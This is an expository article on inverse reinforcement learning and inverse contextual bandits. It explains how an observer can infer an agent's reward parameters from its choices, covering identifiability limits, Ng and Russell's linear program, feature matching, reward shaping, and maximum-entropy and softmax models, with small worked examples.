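# Inferring an Agent's Reward Parameters from Its Choices Alone: Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Contextual Bandits

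## What the observer sees, and what it would mean to recover a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a program. The observer sees the agent's choices and the situations it makes them in, but never the resulting rewards. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) give an everyday example in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*. Two friends go to a casino. One plays the slot machines, and the other sees which machines the player chooses but not what they pay out. The question is whether the friend who watches can work out what the player has come to believe about each machine's average payout.

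Drivers present the same problem on a larger scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an application to 110 million Google Maps trips. The trip data show which roads people took, but not how much they dislike hills. Researchers used the trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, covering trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route recommendations that used this function improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world application.

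### Two models of choice

Most work on the problem models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), where P(s′|s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For a driver, the states could be junctions and the actions the roads leading out of them. An MDP also has a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

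A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total of the rewards that follow from a starting state s₀:

V^π(s₀) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

An optimal policy has the highest value from every state. That highest value, V*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V*(s′) ], with the sum running over the next states s′

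The best action maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A driver may take a slow road because it joins a fast one. So a single choice in an MDP is only indirect evidence about the reward for that choice.

The observer needs some form for the reward function, and a common one is the linear reward model. Each state and action has a list of features x(s, a), such as minutes, metres of climb and a score for scenery, and the reward is their weighted sum:

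r(s, a) = ⟨θ, x(s, a)⟩ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

The vector of weights θ is the reward parameter. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the observer's task for an MDP with the reward function missing. The observer gets either the agent's policy or a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and must find the reward function that best explains them. In the classical set-up, the observer also knows the transition probabilities. This is a strong assumption, and it is much more plausible for a road network than for a hospital ward.

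A contextual bandit is simpler because the agent's choices don't affect which options come next. In each round the agent faces some options with visible features, picks one, and receives a reward of ⟨θ, x⟩ plus random noise. An agent that knows θ can therefore take the best option each round and ignore the future. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, apply the model to liver transplants, where a clinician allocates organs to patients and past allocations have very little effect on which organs arrive next.

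*Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards* (Kong, Zhang and Shen, 2026) describes an observer who sees the options on offer in each round, their features and the agent's pick. The agent sees all of this and also the reward of the option it picked. Neither sees the rewards the other options would have given.

The slot machines make up a multi-armed bandit, in which the same options (the "arms") come back every round. The same notation works here if each machine has its own feature, equal to 1 for that machine and 0 for the rest. θ is then the list of average payouts.

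### Adding a constant, or changing the scale

Suppose that two machines pay 3 and 5 on average, and that the agent knows it and plays the second.

- Add 10 to both payouts and they become 13 and 15. The second machine is still better by 2, so the agent still plays it.
- Multiply both payouts by 10 and they become 30 and 50. The second machine is still better, now by 20, so the agent still plays it.

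The same holds in an MDP that runs for ever. Adding c to every reward adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, which leaves their order alone. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every value by that number, and the order again stays put. (The number has to be positive. Multiplying by −1 turns the best policy into the worst, and multiplying by 0 makes all policies tie.)

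*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the extreme case, in which every action in every state brings the same reward. All behaviour is then optimal, so a constant reward function is a formally correct explanation of any agent. The agent's reward is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the kind the observer gets would not determine it uniquely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who noted in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

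Adding the constant leaves the agent's choices unchanged only if the agent cannot change how long the process lasts. A player who may leave the casino at any time has a new reason to stay if every pull brings an extra 10. In a bandit, the observer could also add a different constant in each round without changing the choices, because all the options in that round would gain equally. Choices therefore carry no information about a feature that the options on offer always share. If every film on a list is in English, the viewer's picks don't show how much the viewer likes English. In an MDP, a bonus for reaching one state usually changes behaviour, since the agent can steer towards it. The exception is reward shaping, which adds bonuses that come to the same total whichever path the agent takes.

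An observer can't learn the scale of the rewards if the size of the gap between options' values doesn't affect the agent's choices. It does under softmax choice, where the agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(value/λ) and λ is the noise level. Such an agent makes fewer mistakes when the rewards are larger. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so an observer who knows λ can learn the scale.

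### Four things to recover

"Recovering the reward" can mean any of four things, and a method that fails at one of them may do perfectly well at another.

The most ambitious target is the exact reward, every number in θ. Choices alone usually don't determine it, since they leave at least the constant unknown, so recovering it requires outside information. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, assume that the observer of a bandit knows what the best machine pays, but not which machine it is. They note that without this assumption one can instead estimate the suboptimality gaps. An option's gap Δ is the difference between the best available option's average reward and its own.

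Estimating gaps is an example of a more modest goal, which is to recover the reward up to changes that don't affect behaviour. This is enough for many purposes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so the data contain no tax cut to learn from. Economists inferred what car buyers want from their behaviour under the high tax, then predicted what they would do under other taxes. They found that Denmark could cut the tax on new cars, raise the one on fuel, and end up with better-off citizens, more revenue and lower carbon dioxide emissions. They could not have learned this from a description of how Danes behave under the present tax. But the calculation is reliable only if the remaining uncertainty about the reward also makes no difference under the new taxes. Adding a constant to the reward or multiplying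 it by a positive number doesn't affect behaviour in any environment of fixed length. Other changes to a reward leave behaviour the same in the environment where the observer watched but alter it elsewhere.

An observer who only wants to act well can settle for a policy that performs as well as the agent's. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm for this. The algorithm may never find the expert's unknown reward function, but the policy it produces performs nearly as well as the expert's under that function. Kong and colleagues have the same aim for contextual bandits. They doubt that an observer who doesn't see rewards can determine θ, because many values of θ rank the options the same way. They measure success by predictive regret, the average reward lost per decision by someone who acts on the observer's estimate.

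Lost reward, the difference in value between the two policies, is a better measure of error than the obvious alternatives, which Arora and Doshi consider. The distance between the inferred reward and the true one is misleading because two reward functions can be far apart yet differ only by a constant. Counting the states in which the two policies disagree is also misleading, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the whole task. But computing lost reward requires the true reward, so it is useful in simulations and theorems but not for checking an estimate in the field.

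*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) arranges such measures from weak to strong. The weakest requires only that the observer's estimate identify the best action, and the strongest requires the full set of rewards. At the casino, an estimate that identifies the best machine but ranks all the others in the wrong order is perfect by the weakest measure, but it is a poor guide to choosing another machine if the best one breaks down.

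The last target is the agent's own beliefs about the reward. A player who has had three bad pulls on the best machine may avoid it for the next hour because they wrongly estimate its payout. Hüyük and colleagues want to recover both the true θ and how the agent's beliefs change over time, and they separate what an agent ought to be optimising from what it appears to be optimising. Someone who wants to know whether a new guideline changed how doctors allocate livers would look at the beliefs. Petriconi and colleagues go further and argue that, without extra information, beliefs are the only reward-related quantity that an observer can learn from an agent that is still learning. That seems too strong as a general claim, since Guo and colleagues estimate true payouts from a learner's choices. However, they need to know the learner's algorithm, which is a good deal of extra information.

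### Agents that are still learning

An agent's beliefs about its rewards differ from its true rewards only if it is a learner, meaning that it is still finding out its reward function from the rewards it receives. A settled agent already knows its reward function and follows a fixed policy.

The usual score for a learner is its regret, the total expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. In a bandit this is the sum of the gaps of the options it picks. If one machine pays 0.6 on average and another pays 0.5, a player who gives the worse machine 40 pulls out of 1,000 has a regret of 40 × 0.1 = 4. A learner cannot expect zero regret, because it has to explore, which means choosing options to learn what they pay rather than because they look best. If it explores too little, it can give up on the best machine after one unlucky pull. If it explores at a constant rate forever,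 its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Good algorithms explore less over time, so that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Researchers call such learners low-regret or no-regret, and two families of them appear often.

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner pulls the machine with the highest score, which is the machine's average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks as it is pulled more. In the standard version that Guo and colleagues study, with payouts between 0 and 1 and T rounds in all, the bonus after n pulls is √(2 log T / n). With T = 1,000, if machine A has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls, its score is 0.6 + 0.37 = 0.97. If machine B has averaged 0.4 over 25 pulls, its score is 0.4 + 0.74 = 1.14. The learner pulls B, although B has the lower average. If the averages hold, it keeps pulling B until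 B has had 43 pulls, when B's score drops below A's. An observer who knows the rule can work out both bonuses by counting pulls, but can't see the averages. In a contextual bandit, the learner applies the same idea but computes every option's score from a single estimate of θ.

Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and explores at random. The learner's current belief is a probability distribution over θ. In each round it draws one θ from that distribution, picks the option that would be best if the drawn value were true, sees the reward, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. As Petriconi and colleagues explain, the learner therefore picks each option with exactly the probability it assigns to that option being best. Suppose its belief about machine A is a bell curve centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its belief about machine B is an independent bell curve centred on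 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that B is better is then about 4 per cent, and the learner pulls B with that probability. With bell-curve beliefs and noise of a known size, the payouts affect only the centres of the curves, while the widths depend only on the starting belief and which machines the learner has pulled. An observer who knows the starting belief and the noise can thus track how unsure the learner is without seeing any payouts.

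### Russell's question

Russell put the inverse problem to AI researchers in 1998. His observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and of what the agent senses, along with a model of its environment. The aim, in the words that Guo and colleagues quote, is "to output the reward function that the agent is optimizing". According to Arora and Doshi, one motive was to model human and animal behaviour, for which a reward function is hard to write by hand. Another was that reward functions transfer better than policies, since a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while the reward function behind it still applies.

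Russell also asked whether the observer could determine the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Most later work assumed an agent that had finished learning and acted at least roughly optimally. Guo and colleagues think this assumption discards information, and they have a strong case for bandits. Once a player has settled on one machine, the observer can tell that the others are worse but not by how much. A player who is still learning gives up on a terrible machine quickly and takes far longer to rule out one that is nearly as good as the best, so the timing is evidence about the size of the gap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Russell, returned to the question in 2026 with a more practical concern. A film recommendation system may be learning from the choices of someone who is still finding out which films they like, and who tries a range of genres before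 deciding on thrillers. If the system treats every early pick as a considered preference, it will misjudge what that viewer likes.

Whether an observer can succeed, and at which of the four targets, depends on the answers to three questions.

In an MDP, the agent's actions affect which states it reaches later, so the observer has to separate an action's immediate reward from the value of the states it leads to. Actions in a bandit have no such effect, so an agent that has finished learning simply compares the immediate rewards it expects from the available options.

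An agent that already knows its reward makes all its choices from one policy, so the observer can pool them and estimate that policy more accurately with more data. But while an agent is still learning, its policy keeps changing in response to rewards the observer cannot see.

What the observer can infer from a choice depends on the agent's decision rule, so it matters whether the observer knows that rule. The player in the earlier example has pulled machine A 100 times and machine B 25 times, and now pulls B. If the player is a settled agent who always takes the best option, B pays at least as much as A. If the player follows the UCB rule above, the observer can conclude only that A's average so far is at most 0.37 higher than B's, the difference between the two bonuses. If the player uses Thompson sampling, the observer learns almost nothing from one pull of B and has to find out how often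 such pulls happen.

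## An optimal agent in a known environment: Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning

The easiest agent to study knows its reward and never makes a mistake, and it acts in an environment whose transition probabilities the observer also knows. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out exactly which rewards are compatible with such an agent's behaviour. Usually a great many rewards are compatible, so Ng and Russell also proposed ways to pick one.

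### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Suppose there are d states and the reward depends only on the agent's current state. If each state has its own feature, as each slot machine did earlier, θ is the list of the states' rewards. The observer sees the whole policy π. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under that policy, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Let P_a be the corresponding table for an agent that takes action a in every state.

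Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, go through the derivation.

1. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. For all states at once, v = θ + γP_π v. Solving for v gives v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹θ, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is below 1.
2. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average, so P_π v ≥ P_a v in every row and for every action a. The current state's reward drops out, since the agent gets it whatever it does next.
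3. Putting the first line into the second gives the condition on θ:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ θ ≥ 0 for every action a

The observer knows everything to the left of θ, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities in θ, one for each state and each action the agent did not choose there. A grid of 25 squares with four actions gives 75 inequalities. A reward satisfies all the inequalities if and only if the policy is optimal for it. Checking one changed action at a time is enough, because if no single change helps in any state, no combination of changes helps.

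Setting θ = 0 turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0, so zero reward always satisfies them, as does any other constant reward. Researchers now use the term "feasible set" for all the rewards that satisfy the inequalities. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as the entire set of objectives that the agent may be optimising. If the agent is optimal, the set contains the true reward, but the inequalities don't identify which one it is.

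### An example with two states

An example has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. In either state the agent can stay or cross to the other. The observer sees the agent cross from A to B and stay at B.

At B the agent receives θ_B at every step, so v(B) = θ_B/(1 − 0.9) = 10θ_B. From A it receives θ_A once and reaches B a step later, so v(A) = θ_A + 0.9 × 10θ_B = θ_A + 9θ_B. Crossing from A is optimal if v(B) ≥ v(A), which means 10θ_B ≥ θ_A + 9θ_B, or θ_B ≥ θ_A. Staying at B is optimal under the same condition. The whole policy therefore implies only that B's reward is at least as large as A's. The rewards (θ_A, θ_B) = (0, 1), (0, 100), (0.9, 1) and (0, 0) all fit.

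Three of these rewards differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. Multiplying (0, 1) by 100 gives (0, 100), and dividing it by 10 and adding 0.9 gives (0.9, 1). Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the three as one reward in different units. The reward (0, 0) is different, but no observation can exclude it.

With two states, then, the observer learns nearly everything about the reward, but this changes with a third state, C. Suppose the agent can go from any state to any other, and always goes to B and stays there. The same arithmetic gives θ_B ≥ θ_A and θ_B ≥ θ_C, but doesn't determine how θ_A compares with θ_C. The rewards (0, 1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1, 0), listed in the order A, B, C, both fit, and no change of units turns one into the other. If someone closed off B, an agent with the first reward would settle at C and an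 agent with the second at A.

### Choosing one reward with a linear program

Ng and Russell choose among the feasible rewards with two rules of thumb. They prefer a reward under which the agent's action is much better than the next-best one, on the thought that this explains most strongly why the agent chose it. They also prefer small rewards, and ideally rewards that are zero in most states. The observer solves:

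maximize Σ over states s of [ margin in s ] − κ Σ over states s of |θ_s|

subject to the optimality inequalities and to |θ_s| ≤ r_max in every state

The margin in s is the expected value of the next state under the agent's action, minus the same quantity under the best alternative. The weight κ sets how heavily large rewards count against a solution. The cap r_max is necessary because without it the observer could increase the margins without limit by scaling up the rewards. The value under the best alternative is not a linear expression, but the observer can replace it with one extra variable per state, and standard software then solves the problem quickly.

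Zhu and colleagues derive a threshold for κ above which the penalty outweighs any margin and the program returns θ = 0. The usual advice is to set κ just below this threshold, which gives the simplest nonzero reward. In the two-state example, each margin is θ_B − θ_A, so the total is 2(θ_B − θ_A) and the threshold is 2. With a cap of 1, the program returns (−1, 1) when κ is below 2 and (0, 0) when κ is above 2. Shifting and rescaling (−1, 1) gives the equivalent reward (0, 1).

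In the three-state example, the program gives A and C the same reward for every value of κ. The margin depends only on the better of the two, so raising one above the other reduces the margin with no benefit in return. If C's true reward is 0.9 and A's is 0, the program does not recover the difference, because the behaviour contains no information about A and C. The equal rewards are a guess produced by the rules of thumb.

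Ng and Russell tested the program on a 5 × 5 grid, in which the agent travels from the lower-left corner to the upper-right corner and moves in a random direction 30 per cent of the time. The GitHub user Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, rebuilt the test and got a reward close to the true one. Zhu and colleagues report more detailed results for a 16 × 16 grid with a 10 per cent chance of a random move. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (a random guess would score about 0, and a perfect match 1). Its optimal policy matched the agent's in 94 per cent of squares, and the computation took 1.65 seconds. The inequalities guarantee that the agent's policy is optimal under the recovered reward, so in the remaining squares two actions presumably tie and the software picked the other one.

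The method easily fails if the agent isn't optimal for a single fixed reward. Zhu and colleagues are interested in laboratory animals that pursue one subgoal after another, but their test case is a snake on a 48 × 48 grid that chases a reward, eats it, and then chases the next one wherever it appears. The snake may cross the same square heading left at one time and right at another, so an observer who fits one reward to the whole run is likely to get θ = 0. Zhu and colleagues instead cut the run at the moments when the goal moves and fit a separate reward to each piece. They supplied those moments themselves in the snake test, but an observer of real animals would have to estimate them.

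### Large state spaces and sampled trajectories

A list with one reward per state is no use when the state is a car's position and speed, which can take infinitely many values. For such cases Ng and Russell use the linear reward model, r(s) = ⟨θ, x(s)⟩. The value of a policy is then linear in θ as well:

V^π = θ₁V₁^π + θ₂V₂^π + … + θ_d V_d^π

Here V_i^π is the policy's value when feature i alone is the reward. The optimality conditions therefore stay linear, but there are infinitely many of them, so the observer checks only a sample of states. There may also be no combination of the chosen features that makes the agent exactly optimal, so a violated inequality counts against θ without ruling it out.

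Ng and Russell tested their method on the mountain-car problem, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill and the true reward is −1 per step until it does. The observer's features were 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. According to Shaz-5, the recovered reward captures the structure of the true one.

Usually the observer has some trajectories and not the full policy. Ng and Russell's third algorithm handles this case with a loop, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out step by step:

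1. Start a list of rival policies with one random policy.
2. Estimate how much of each feature the agent collects, by averaging over its trajectories, and do the same for every rival by simulation.
3. Use a linear program to find the θ under which the agent outperforms the rivals by the most.
4. Compute the optimal policy for that θ, add it to the list of rivals, and go back to step 2.

Each new rival does at least as well as the agent under the current θ, so the next θ must explain why the agent doesn't behave that way. Ng and Russell ran the loop on a continuous version of the grid, a unit square in which each move covers 0.2 plus noise and only one corner region gives a reward. Shaz-5 describes the solutions as reasonable, but according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), methods that add constraints in this way have no general guarantee.

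### Matching the agent's features

Abbeel and Ng kept the loop and supplied the guarantee, by giving up on θ. They define a policy's feature expectations as the discounted total of each feature that it collects:

μ(π) = E[ x(s₀) + γx(s₁) + γ²x(s₂) + … ]

In the two-state example, an agent that starts at A has μ = (1, 9), because it spends one step at A and the discounted equivalent of nine at B. Under the linear reward model, the value of a policy is ⟨θ, μ(π)⟩. Now suppose that an imitator finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the agent's, μ_E. If θ has length at most 1, the difference in value is

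|⟨θ, μ(π̃)⟩ − ⟨θ, μ_E⟩| ≤ ‖θ‖ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

This is true for every θ of that size, including the agent's. The imitator therefore earns almost exactly as much reward as the agent under the agent's θ, even though neither the imitator nor the observer ever learns what that θ is. The agent doesn't have to be optimal. If it is mediocre, the imitator is guaranteed to do about as well as it does.

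In each round the algorithm looks for the θ of length at most 1 under which the agent beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin. If that margin is ε or less, it stops. Otherwise it computes the optimal policy for that θ and adds it to the collection. There may be no single policy in the final collection that matches the agent, but a mixture of them does. The imitator draws one policy at random at the start, with suitable probabilities, and follows it throughout. The θ in each round is the trade-off on which the imitator is furthest behind the agent, not an estimate of the agent's reward.

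Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows roughly as d/((1 − γ)²ε²), apart from a logarithm. They also prove that m trajectories are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2d/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2d/δ)

With ten features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 1 (a tenth of the highest value possible), the bound is about 12,000 trajectories. In practice the method needed far fewer. One of the two researchers drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced each style from its single drive. When the driver tried to hit other cars, the discounted collision score was 0.117 for the driver and 0.133 for the algorithm. When the driver tried to avoid them, the scores were 0.0000 and 0.0001.

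The weights behind these policies mostly looked sensible, with a penalty on collisions for the careful style and a bonus for the aggressive one. But in a third style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars, and the algorithm gave collisions a small positive weight of 0.009. The imitation was good, but it would be wrong to read that weight as a preference, because the driver wasn't trying to hit anyone.

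### Reward shaping, and taking a reward somewhere else

Matching features ensures good performance only in the environment where the observer watched the agent. To predict what the agent would do elsewhere, the observer needs to infer a reward. Arora and Doshi say that rewards transfer better than policies. This is true of the agent's actual reward, but not of every reward that fits its behaviour.

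Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied a related problem in designing rewards rather than inferring them. Engineers often add bonuses to a reward to help a program learn faster, but sometimes the program then learns the wrong thing. Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, one step forward and one step back earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so the bicycle does best by going round in circles for ever. In 1998, two researchers reported that a simulated bicycle had circled its starting point in this way, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

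The remedy is to charge for steps back what one pays for steps forward. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path the bonuses add up to [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). That term depends only on where the agent starts, so the optimal policies stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, adding bonuses of this form is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour when nothing else is known about the MDP.

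This is another source of ambiguity for an observer. In the two-state example with true reward (0, 1), suppose Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| Cross from A to B | 0 | 9 |
| Stay at B | 1 | 0 |
| Cross from B to A | 1 | −9 |

Under the true reward the agent likes being at B. Under the shaped one it likes crossing to B and dislikes leaving. An agent with either reward crosses from A and stays at B, so the observer can't tell them apart. (Ng and Russell's theorem, as given above, excludes the shaped version by assuming that rewards depend only on the state. That is an assumption about the agent, and its behaviour here doesn't support or contradict it.)

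Now suppose the way from A to B closes, so an agent that tries to cross from A stays where it is, but the way from B to A remains open. An agent at B with the true reward stays there, for a total of 10. An agent with the shaped reward gets 0 for staying. If it crosses to A, it loses 9 and then gets 9 at every later step for trying to cross back, even though it fails, for a total of −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72. So it leaves B, and by the true reward it earns 1 instead of 10.

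The problem comes from attaching the bonus to the action "cross from A". If the observer had attached it to arriving at B, as in the formula for F, a failed crossing would earn no bonus and the bonuses would still cancel. But as long as every crossing succeeds, the two descriptions fit the data equally well.

### Shrinking the set of possible rewards

Watching the same agent in several environments can remove some of this ambiguity. In Amin and Singh's analysis, no number of experiments can determine the units of the reward or rule out the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything. They therefore rescale every reward so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1, and they don't require the observer to identify an indifferent agent. Any other ambiguity, such as whether C is better than A, comes from the particular experiment and can be resolved by others.

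If the observer can set the transition probabilities freely, it can infer the rest of the reward from a few tests. To compare two states, the observer builds the two-state example, in which the agent can stay in either state or cross to the other. The state where the agent settles is at least as good as the other. One experiment can test d/2 separate pairs at once, so a knockout tournament finds the best state after about log₂ d experiments, and another finds the worst. In each remaining state, the observer then lets the agent choose between staying there for ever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. If states A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 0.9, an agent at C turns down a 50 or 75 per cent chance of B and accepts only above 90 per cent. The observer halves the interval of possible rewards after each choice,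 for all states in parallel, until it knows every reward to within ε.

The total number of experiments grows as log(d/ε). For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 are enough. This is a striking result for a problem that many people had called ill-posed, though it asks a lot. The observer has to be able to rebuild the world at will, and the agent has to understand each new world and act optimally in it. (If the agent makes mistakes in a known way, two environments can be enough.)

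Amin and Singh also consider an observer with less power, who can only put up walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured error as the largest mistake about any single square's reward. With one maze, the best of 1,300 attempts with Ng and Russell's selection rule still had an error above 5. The observer then added mazes one at a time, each time choosing the one it estimated would eliminate the most candidate rewards in the worst case. After 25 mazes the error was 0.27. With 25 randomly chosen mazes it was 0.97 at best, nearly as large as the reward of each of the five lesser squares. Choosing the mazes deliberately reached that level after 16.

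An observer who can't alter the environment may be able to watch other agents in it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding agents known to be imperfect can shrink the feasible set considerably. In the two-state example, suppose that a second agent has the same reward but stays wherever it starts. From A it earns 10θ_A instead of the θ_A + 9θ_B it could have earned, a loss of 9(θ_B − θ_A). If the observer knows that this loss is between 0.45 and 4.5, then θ_B exceeds θ_A by between 0.05 and 0.5. That excludes (0, 1), (0, 100) and even (0, 0), but not (0.9, 1).

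*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not assume an optimal agent. It proves that the feasible set keeps shrinking as imperfect demonstrations are added, gives conditions for recovering the reward, and tests the approach on a grid and on fine-tuning a language model. In the two-state example, though, the observer got the scale from knowing how much the second agent was losing. That figure has to be supplied separately because it can't be inferred from the agents' choices.

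## An agent that chooses noisily, watched in one environment or in two

An agent that never makes a mistake leaves much of its reward hidden. In the three-state example, the agent always went to B, so the observer could not find out whether C was better than A. If the agent sometimes goes to A or C, the observer can count how often it chooses each, which is evidence about which is better.

The standard model of such an agent is softmax choice, with one addition for an MDP: the value of an action includes what comes after it. Call that value Q(s, a), and call the value of being in a state v(s). Then

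Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ over actions b of exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

v(s) = λ log Σ over actions b of exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

The last line replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoothed version. As λ shrinks to zero, v(s) approaches the value of the best action and the agent becomes optimal. Cao and colleagues explain that an agent behaves exactly this way if it maximizes its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Researchers therefore call it an entropy-regularized agent.

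Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking logs gives

λ log [ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

So the frequencies show how much better one action is than another, not just which is best. Suppose λ = 1, γ = 0.9 as before, and A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 0.9. Every state offers the same three moves, so the states' values differ only by their own rewards. The agent goes to each state with probability proportional to exp(0.9 × the state's reward), which is 18 per cent for A, 43 per cent for B and 39 per cent for C. If the rewards are 0.9, 1 and 0 instead, the probabilities for A and C swap, so the observer can tell the two cases apart.

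But the agent must make mistakes often enough for the observer to estimate how frequent they are. With λ = 0.1, the agent with the first set of rewards goes to A about once in 11,000 moves, so the observer needs a very long record to estimate how bad A is.

### Maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, is one of two methods that made this model of choice standard. The observer starts with a probability distribution over reward functions, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those under which the observed actions were likely. An action's likelihood is a softmax of its value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. This value differs slightly from the Q above. The result is a distribution over reward functions, which shows how uncertain the answer is. But if two reward functions predict the same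 behaviour, no amount of data changes their relative probability from what the observer assumed at the start.

Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. If the outcome of each action is certain, a softmax agent with a fixed number of steps and no discounting follows each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(total reward/λ). When λ = 1, a route with a total reward 1 lower than another's is exp(−1), or 37 per cent, as likely. The observer picks the θ that makes the recorded trajectories most likely. At that θ, the softmax agent collects the same average features as the observed agent, so the method matches features as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does. Many distributions over trajectories have these average features, and the method selects the most random of them.

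When actions have uncertain outcomes, the 2008 formula multiplies these weights by the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues point out that an entropy-regularized agent doesn't behave quite that way. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, uses the softmax agent defined above.

### What one environment leaves open

Cao and colleagues worked out what an observer could learn from unlimited data on a softmax agent, given λ, γ and the transition probabilities. The sum in the formula for π equals exp(v(s)/λ), so the formula simplifies to

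π(a|s) = exp( [ Q(s, a) − v(s) ] / λ )

Taking logs, writing out Q and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right except v, which the behaviour doesn't determine. For any function v, the formula gives a reward that produces the observed policy. Substituting that reward into the definition of Q makes exp(Q(s, a)/λ) equal to π(a|s) × exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum over actions is exp(v(s)/λ), as the definition of v requires.

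Counting unknowns leads to the same answer. With two states and two actions, there are four rewards. The policy gives one independent number per state, because the two probabilities in a state add up to 1. That leaves 4 − 2 = 2 unknowns, v(A) and v(B). In general, with N states and K actions, there are NK rewards and N(K − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves N unknowns.

In the two-state example with true rewards 0 at A and 1 at B, and λ = 1, the agent heads for B 71 per cent of the time from either state. Here are three of the rewards that fit:

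| Action | v = (12.41, 13.41) | v = (12.41, 3.41) | v = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | −1.24 |
| Cross from A to B | 0 | 9 | −0.34 |
| Stay at B | 1 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Cross from B to A | 1 | −9 | −1.24 |

The first column is the true reward, and the second is the shaped reward from the previous section. In the third, both states have the same value, so the agent has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues note that many methods tacitly assume a constant v, and so treat the agent as short-sighted.

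A shaped reward turns up here because subtracting Φ from v adds the shaping bonus γ Σ P(s′|s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. For a softmax agent with known λ, shaping is the only ambiguity left. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state. The softmax agent's choices reveal much more about the reward than the optimal agent's, which could not separate (0, 1) from (0, 100).

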